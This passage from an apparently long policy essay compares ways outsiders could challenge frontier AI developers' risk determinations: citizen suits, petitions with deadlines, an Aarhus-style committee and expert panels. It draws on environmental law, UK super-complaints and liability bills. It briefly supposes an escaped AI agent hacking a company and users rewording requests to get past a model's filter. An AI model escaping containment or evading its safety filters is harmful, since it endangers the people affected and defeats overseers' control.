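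Ebbesson's main concern about the Committee is its delays, which he blames on too many cases and too few resources. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg report that his successor as chair, Áine Ryall, told governments at the 2025 meeting that the Committee had met their timetable "at enormous cost".

Governments fund this work through voluntary contributions, and many have not paid enough. Margarida Martins accuses some governments of withholding money to weaken a body that criticises them, but gives no direct evidence of that motive. She wrote the article, *Aarhus Convention: the public loves it, States not so much* (2026), for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups. The EU urged all parties in June to settle their unpaid contributions, according to the Council of the EU's *Statements by the EU and its Member States* (2026).

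The Committee now holds some of its regular meetings online, and its chair has proposed spending less time checking whether governments carry out past recommendations, which would free time for new complaints. But governments already comply slowly, and less follow-up would make it easier for them to do nothing.

### How many models would appear before a ruling?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and Astra on 3 September, seven months later. The table below shows how many newer models OpenAI would release before a ruling on an outsider's challenge to one model, if it kept to that interval and released nothing in between. The last column assumes a developer that releases a model every three months.

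| Dispute | Time to a ruling | Newer models, one every seven months | Newer models, one every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal civil case that goes to trial | About 3 years | 5 | 12 |
| *Laidlaw*, from suit to penalty | 4 years 7 months | 7 | 18 |
| Fluoride, from petition to first judgment | 7 years 10 months | 13 | 31 |
| Almaraz reactors, from complaint to Aarhus findings | At least 4 years 2 months | 7 | 16 |
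| UK withdrawal bill, from complaint to Aarhus findings | At least 7 years 9 months | 13 | 31 |

The three-year figure is a rough median for recent years. *Laidlaw* and the fluoride case were unusually hard fought, and appeals made both disputes last longer than the times in the table. Many citizen suits settle without a trial, so a typical one probably ends sooner. But a developer that expects to release a replacement within months has less reason to settle, since it may be able to argue that the dispute no longer matters.

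A late ruling can still be useful if the disputed practice continues. If a court decided that OpenAI's framework had required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the decision would guide later releases under the same wording. A 2029 ruling that Heron's filter had been too weak in 2026 would be much less useful, because the developer would have replaced both the model and the filter by then. Judges can issue temporary orders within weeks, but the challenger usually has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and few outsiders have enough evidence to do that at the start of a case.

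Petitions with a deadline can be much quicker. EPA rejected the fluoride petition in 87 days, so a regulator with a similar deadline could answer a complaint about one model before its developer released the next. But the answer might be poor, as the judge's later criticism of EPA's reasoning suggests, and staff may have to set other complaints aside to meet the deadline, as FDA staff did.

### Screening and grouping complaints

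Stricter entry rules are the easiest way to reduce a backlog. At 2026 talks on the Committee's workload, one suggestion was to decide quickly, in summary form, whether a complaint is admissible. Landmark Chambers doubts that such procedural changes will be enough. Hopeless complaints usually take the least work to reject, so removing them sooner leaves most of the work still to be done.

A demanding threshold saves more time but shifts work to the challenger. A large environmental group may be able to supply facts or expert opinion at the outset, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires, but a small one in a state with few lawyers may not. For AI, a fairer threshold might require the challenger to identify the disputed statement and explain why it matters, without requiring evidence that only the developer holds.

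Regulators could also group complaints. If 30 people reported that rewording a request gets past Heron's filter, regulators could address all the reports in one investigation. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun propose a public database of citizen suits, partly because environmental groups often don't know what others are filing. A similar register of AI complaints would let a critic add evidence to an existing case instead of starting another. But an official who groups complaints too broadly may delay a simple one, such as a complaint about a missing report, until experts have settled a harder question about the same model.

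### Paying for challenges

Screening and grouping challenges don't help places where no one can afford to sue. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun propose that courts normally award legal fees to groups that win cases where official enforcement is weak, where violations harm people's health, or where pollution falls mainly on disadvantaged communities. They also suggest giving the plaintiffs in such cases a share of the fines. Both ideas would direct money to neglected places, but a group would still have to pay its lawyers and experts until it won. They considered government grants, which would solve that problem, but concluded that political opposition would defeat them.

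Cost caps like the UK's limit what claimants owe if they lose, but they don't pay for the claimants' own experts, which could be the largest expense in a dispute over a model's abilities. A public fund could pay for independent tests that both sides could use. Its managers would need to be independent of both the developers and the government, since either could otherwise withhold money from inconvenient critics.

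### Would AI help challengers or bury officials in complaints?

AI tools could make some challenges much less work. An AI system could repeat the volunteer's work on Alder Plating for every plant in the state each month, and draft the notices. This would most help groups with few staff. An AI system could also compare each new version of a developer's safety framework with the last and point out any promises that had been removed.

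The same tools also make weak complaints easier to produce. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, surged in 2025, but new inquiries rose by only 19 per cent because most complaints fell outside her remit, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. That surge, which AI may not have caused, shows that complaints can rise much faster than useful cases.

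Weak complaints do more harm the longer officials take to recognise them. Suppose a regulator receives 100 complaints a year, spends half a day screening each one, and investigates 65 of them for 20 days each. That takes 1,350 working days. If people use AI tools to file 400 additional, baseless complaints that officials can reject in half a day each, the workload rises by about 15 per cent. If the new complaints are so well written that each takes three days to reject, it rises by almost 90 per cent.

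Officials could use AI to screen complaints as well. The Brussels Times reports that the Ombudsman's office is testing AI on routine tasks, but the Ombudsman insists that AI should not help decide whether a complaint is admissible. This protects people from having a machine wrongly reject their complaint, but her staff must still check admissibility by hand, and that is the work a flood of AI-written complaints would increase most.

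## How would each kind of challenge work for AI?

No single kind of challenge suits all four complaints about a risk determination. A court can decide whether a developer broke a written promise, but a dispute over whether a model is safe requires a decision-maker with technical staff and access to confidential evidence.

### How AI compares with pollution

A regulator set the zinc limit in Alder Plating's permit at 2 milligrams per litre, whereas Heron's developer chose its own threshold, "meaningful help" to a novice. AI laws contain numbers, such as 10²⁶ computing operations or a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but these determine which companies the law covers and when they must report, not how safe a model must be.

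A developer, unlike Alder, can withhold most of its test results. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, calls developers' practices "often highly opaque". US court files are normally public, so a judge would have to seal any evidence that could help an attacker, such as prompts that defeat Heron's filter.

A pathogen made with Heron's help would threaten everyone, but none exists yet, so hardly anyone could show the injury that federal courts require. Hugging Face is an exception because it could point to the intrusion it suffered in July 2026.

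Models change much faster than factories. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that developers update their models almost weekly, and he recommends regulating the company instead of the model. For the same reason, a ruling on how a company tests its models would stay relevant longer than a ruling on a single model.

There are also far fewer defendants in AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. One watchdog can read everything that five companies publish, while no river group could do the same for every polluter in Texas. But each lab can outspend any challenger, and would have good reason to if a ruling could affect every future model.

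With both AI and pollution, outsiders depend on what companies report about themselves, and officials are free not to act. But outsiders can count on learning only what the law requires companies to report. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the state's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. A factory that exceeded its permit would have had to report the violation.

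### Five designs

The three US state laws on frontier AI use one of the designs below, enforcement by officials only. The other four adapt existing procedures to AI, and a legislature could change any of the details.

| Design | Who may file | Grounds | Who decides | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials only | Anyone can send a tip, but only officials can sue | Missing determination, framework breach, misleading statement | The attorney general, then a court | None | Penalty |
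| Citizen suit | Any person or group, after 60 days' notice | Breach of the developer's own framework | A court | None | Order to comply, penalty payable to the state, legal fees |
| Petition | Any group that identifies the disputed statement and explains the problem | All four | A regulator, subject to court review | 90 days | Reasoned answer, which may lead to an investigation or order |
| Standing committee | Anyone | Framework breach, or a poorly explained determination | Independent experts | Six months | Published findings and recommendations |
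| Expert panel or auditor | Outsiders can submit evidence, but the panel chooses its cases | All four, especially a wrong conclusion | The panel, then a regulator | Three months | Report, and a referral that the regulator must answer |

### Enforcement by officials only

Officials can demand internal documents before they sue. California subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion on 29 September, seven weeks before filing its lawsuit, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

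Officials can also ignore a complaint without saying so. A legislature could cheaply reduce this problem by requiring the attorney general's office to publish a yearly list of the complaints it received and what it did about each, with sensitive details removed.

### A citizen suit over a broken framework

A citizen suit would let a watchdog enforce a developer's framework when the attorney general doesn't, without asking a judge to decide whether the model is safe.

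The Midas Project made a second allegation in September 2026 that would suit such a procedure. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires, and promised in it to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 or Astra. It had assessed both under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

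Anyone can check whether a report contains risk tiers. A judge would only have to decide whether the framework promised them and whether anything else in OpenAI's reports was equivalent. OpenAI might publish the tiers during the 60-day notice period, which would give the public a determination it didn't have before. But if OpenAI then put Astra in the lowest tier for loss of control, the Midas Project couldn't sue over that choice.

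An AI law based on the Clean Water Act would need to treat a skipped pre-release test as a continuing breach for as long as the developer offers the untested model. A developer that skips a test it promised breaks its framework on release day, and nobody can run a pre-release test afterwards. The developer could otherwise argue that it was too late to sue under the *Gwaltney* rule, which bars suits over wholly past violations.

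A federal citizen suit would also face the constitutional objections that the Justice Department raised in the NAACP's case against xAI. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the department argued that the case conflicts with federal enforcement priorities, including US leadership in AI. It could make the same argument against almost any suit targeting a frontier developer. A state law enforced in state courts would avoid these objections and the federal injury rule, but Congress could pre-empt the law.

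### A petition that the regulator must answer

The United Kingdom already has a procedure of this kind, the super-complaint. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, government-designated consumer groups can complain to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA can disagree with the complaint, but it must publish a response within 90 days stating whether it will act and why.

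In September 2018, the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about companies that charged loyal customers more than new ones for services such as insurance and broadband. The CMA had a deadline to respond, and in December it agreed that there was a problem and recommended reforms, some of them to other regulators. The financial regulator's ban on the practice in home and motor insurance did not take effect until January 2022, more than three years after the complaint.

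A group that dislikes the answer can ask for a review. In 2009, the CMA's predecessor rejected a super-complaint from the Campaign for Real Ale, a beer drinkers' group, about pubs that have to buy beer from their landlords. After the group went to a tribunal, the authority agreed to consult further, but it reached the same conclusion in 2010.

The Online Safety Act 2023 extended super-complaints to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. This version is closer to an AI dispute because the complaint can be about a material risk of significant harm, even if nobody has been harmed yet. A complaint about only one service must be particularly important or concern effects on a particularly large number of people, and many complaints about frontier models would meet that test.

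Letting the government choose which groups can file complaints would limit the number of complaints. But it would also let the government choose its critics, and a watchdog with a handful of staff might not qualify. Under the design in the table, any group can file a complaint, but it must identify the statement it disputes.

A petition is useful only if the regulator that receives it can obtain evidence and order changes. The EU's AI Office has those powers, so the EU would mainly need to let more people complain and add a deadline. California has no agency responsible for judging whether a developer's conclusion is right, so it would have to create one or give the task to an existing office. The legislature would also have to choose how closely courts review the regulator's answers to petitions. If judges accept any reasonable answer, the regulator can give thin reasons without being overturned.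 If they decide the question afresh, a single petition can last for years, as the fluoride case did.

### A standing committee open to the public

An Aarhus-style committee for AI could hear complaints from anyone in the member countries, without charging them or requiring them to show legal standing. It would need more staff than the Aarhus Committee has to answer within six months.

Scholars appear to have written little about such a treaty, or about citizen suits against frontier developers. *The Right to AI* (2025), which comes fairly close, argues that people affected by AI have a right to help govern it, including by "determining acceptable risks", and proposes local AI councils and public audits. These could give people a say in where a threshold should be, which none of the other designs does. But a local council would struggle to obtain a frontier developer's confidential test results.

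The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. It obliges member countries to offer remedies, including a way for affected people to complain to national authorities. A conference of the member governments oversees the treaty, but no committee hears complaints from the public.

A treaty committee would normally judge governments. The Midas Project could complain to the committee that California provides no effective way to challenge OpenAI, but not that OpenAI broke its framework. To judge companies directly, the committee would need their consent or a law that gave it authority over them.

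The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, a set of standards for responsible business, offer a precedent. Each government that follows them must run a National Contact Point, where anyone with a legitimate interest can complain that a company has broken the guidelines. The contact point can offer mediation and publish a statement, but it can't order the company to do anything, and the company can refuse to take part. An AI committee with similar powers would depend on publicity, which might be enough to make a developer clarify an ambiguous sentence, but probably not to make it withdraw a profitable model.

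### An expert panel or auditor that can escalate

Expert assessors are best placed to judge whether a developer's conclusion is wrong. Proposals differ most over what happens when assessors find a problem.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that the center could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Separate yearly audits would check compliance with the developer's own framework, but nobody would rule on disputed redactions. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

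The escalation design falls between these two proposals. The panel can't stop a release, but it can send its findings to a regulator, who must then act or publish reasons for not acting. The EU's scientific panel can already send alerts, although the Commission doesn't have to act on them. Outsiders would gain more from such a panel if they could submit evidence and receive a short explanation when it declined a case.

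Ball would rely on private bodies that the government authorises. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that joined would have to meet one body's standards. In return, people harmed when its customers misused a model could not sue it. Competition among the bodies could improve their methods but could also make them lenient, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against leniency. His plan would give outsiders no new way to challenge a determination, and victims of misuse would lose a claim that they may have today. For example, if a customer used Heron to make a pathogen, the people it infected could sue the customer but not the developer.

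### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute under each design

Suppose all five designs had existed on 10 February 2026, the day Nolan reported the Midas Project's allegation, and the Midas Project had used each of them that day. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, or only for those that also had long-range autonomy.

| Design | What it could have decided | How soon | On what evidence |
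|---|---|---|---|
| Officials only | Whether OpenAI broke its framework or misled the public | No deadline, and no known decision by early December 2026 | Internal documents, under subpoena |
| Citizen suit | Whether OpenAI broke its framework | Suit possible from 11 April 2026; trial around 2029 | Public documents, then internal ones through the court |
| Petition | Whether OpenAI broke its framework, and whether its tests for autonomy were good enough | 11 May 2026 | The complaint, OpenAI's reply and documents the regulator demanded |
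| Standing committee | Whether the framework's wording supported OpenAI's reading | August 2026 with a six-month deadline; about 2030 at the Aarhus Committee's pace | Public documents and written replies |
| Expert panel or auditor | Whether the model had long-range autonomy | About May 2026, if the panel already had access | Confidential results and the panel's own tests |

A lawyer could settle what the framework required by reading it. The petition would probably have produced the earliest official answer, before OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. A judge might have ruled on the wording, perhaps in 2027, well before a trial. But if the judge had preferred OpenAI's reading, the two sides would have needed experts to argue about autonomy, and the case could easily have continued until 2029.

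The public evidence on autonomy is ambiguous. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that GPT-5.3-Codex could take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". The Midas Project could have quoted this as an admission. But OpenAI also wrote that users could steer the model while it worked, and completing a long task under supervision is not the same as working alone. An expert panel could have measured how often the model finished long tasks without supervision, but it would still have had to decide how much autonomy was too much.

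OpenAI could also have ended much of the dispute during the 60-day notice period by rewriting the disputed sentence. It would then have faced no consequence for releasing the model under the old wording, unless the law allowed suits over past breaches.

### The case against private suits

Goldberg and Hansen argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (2025) that only officials should enforce AI rules, and that private suits should be for people who have been injured. They wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist US think tank, and both work for Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies.

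Goldberg and Hansen's main example is an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints. People can claim $1,000 for each violation if a company collects their data without proper disclosure. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they could sue without having suffered any further harm. The number of cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The fast-food chain White Castle faced potential liability of up to $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees. Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found that plaintiffs received $506 on average, while the lawyers received $11.5 million.

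These figures are good evidence against paying plaintiffs a fixed sum for every technical breach. They are weaker evidence against environmental citizen suits, which the paper doesn't discuss. Penalties in those suits go to the Treasury, so a plaintiff can't collect $1,000 for each of thousands of employees. Lawyers can still profit from fees, and groups from settlements, but the sums are much smaller. Legislatures can also repair a badly designed right to sue. In 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery, no matter how many times a company had scanned their finger.

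Goldberg and Hansen prefer that officials first give a company the chance to fix a violation. California's attorney general reported in 2021 that three quarters of the companies notified of violations under the state's privacy law came into compliance. A 60-day notice before a citizen suit gives companies the same chance. They also assert that government action is faster than private litigation, but California's silence on GPT-5.3-Codex shows that officials can be slow too.

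The authors' stronger argument is that finding out whether an AI company has complied can take considerable resources. This is a good reason not to allow private suits over whether a model is safe, but a weaker reason not to allow suits over a missing report. Their examples of AI harm also mostly involve insurance, employment and discrimination, where an injured person can usually be found. If a developer underestimates the risk of a pandemic, there may be no injured person until it is too late to prevent the pandemic.

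### Bills that would let victims sue

Supporters of private suits over AI have mostly proposed liability for harm rather than a right to contest a risk determination. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published two model bills for US states in 2026.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a frontier developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm that its model caused, however careful it had been. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Anyone who suffered such harm could sue. The state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

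The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would apply ordinary product liability law to frontier models, without a catastrophe threshold. Courts would consider whether the developer's testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Developers would have to keep test results and related records for at least six years. If Heron's developer couldn't produce its results, the court could assume they would have counted against it. This would partly solve the problem that the developer holds the evidence, but only for someone the model had already harmed.

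The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025, would create a similar right in federal court. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties or unreasonably dangerous products. The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss and severe emotional distress.

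Both camps would let injured people sue, but they disagree about whether victims need new rights. Goldberg and Hansen think that existing law is enough, and that a company that has complied with AI regulations should be fully protected from penalties. Under both the AI LEAD Act and the product liability bill, compliance would not by itself defeat a claim. Neither camp has proposed letting a watchdog that hasn't been injured sue over a developer's framework.

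### Liability after harm is not a challenge beforehand

A liability case over Heron would begin after someone had used the model to make a pathogen. The court would decide whether Heron had contributed to the harm and who should pay. A challenge brought before any harm would be about whether the evidence justifies releasing Heron, and the remedy might be another test or a better filter. If the law allowed it, the biologist who disputes the developer's conclusion could bring that challenge today, whereas she would have to become a victim before she could bring a liability case.

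The prospect of paying for accidents can still give a developer a reason to prevent them. But liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose Heron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $20 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $20 million. The company would be financially rational to refuse a $50 million safeguard that removed the whole risk.

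Other developers also learn slowly from liability cases. Ball notes that most injury claims end in a dismissal or settlement, so few produce a ruling that other companies can learn from. He adds that only about half of the compensation reaches the victims, and the rest goes to legal fees and other costs.

In some cases, a suit over past harm could also challenge what a developer does next. The AI LEAD Act would let an injured person ask for a court order as well as damages. A company hacked by an escaped AI agent, for example, might ask a judge to make the developer contain its next model better. Such a suit could help protect others from repeated hacking, but it would not help against a catastrophe that happens once.

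### Would enforcement lead developers to promise less?

Alder can't escape a penalty by loosening its own zinc limit, but an AI developer can reduce its risk of a penalty under SB 53 by promising less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder told Forlini.

Suppose Heron's developer is considering a promise that outside biologists will test every model before release, and expects to break it one time in ten. If officials always sought SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the promise would cost an average of $100,000 per release. Adding "where appropriate" to the promise would cut that to almost nothing. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, at which the average would have been $1 million.

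A $100,000 penalty is probably too small to affect what a company with billions in revenue promises, or to make it keep its word if a test would delay an important release. Private suits could have a larger effect because they would bring legal costs, bad publicity and demands for internal documents. Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a product that broke an applicable safety statute would count as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. If a court treated SB 53 as such a statute, one broken promise could help decide a huge claim for damages.

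Developers' behaviour so far doesn't show a clear effect from SB 53's penalties. Most frameworks were already vague in 2025, before the law took effect, so the penalties can't be the main cause of the vagueness. Anthropic's 2026 policy contains softer commitments than its original one, but the company may have concluded that it could not reasonably pause while its rivals continued. OpenAI became more specific after the law took effect by promising risk tiers in four areas. It then released models without publishing any tiers, so the more specific promise did not lead to more information.

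US privacy law has a longer record. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that break their own privacy policies. Many privacy policies are notoriously broad, probably in part because companies fear enforcement, although they also want the freedom to find new uses for people's data.

*Catastrophic Liability*, by contrast, draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. A developer that can show what it tested, and why it thought the results acceptable, is in a better position after an accident than one with no records. But this supports keeping good records more than making firm promises in advance.

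Lawmakers could discourage vague frameworks by requiring that ambiguities be interpreted against the developer, as courts often do with the party that wrote an ambiguous contract. Under that rule, the Midas Project would probably have won the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, since OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. Developers might respond by writing longer and more legalistic frameworks, but readers could at least see what the developers had not promised.

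A law could also stop developers from weakening the promises in their frameworks. The Clean Water Act generally prevents regulators from loosening certain limits when they renew a permit. A similar rule for AI would make developers more cautious about making new promises, since they could never withdraw them. It would also force them to keep running tests that later research had shown to be useless.

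Minimum requirements in the law itself avoid most of these problems, and they also apply to a developer's rivals. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. If California adopted this, a group that suspected OpenAI of failing to monitor a model could cite a duty that OpenAI had not written and could not revise.
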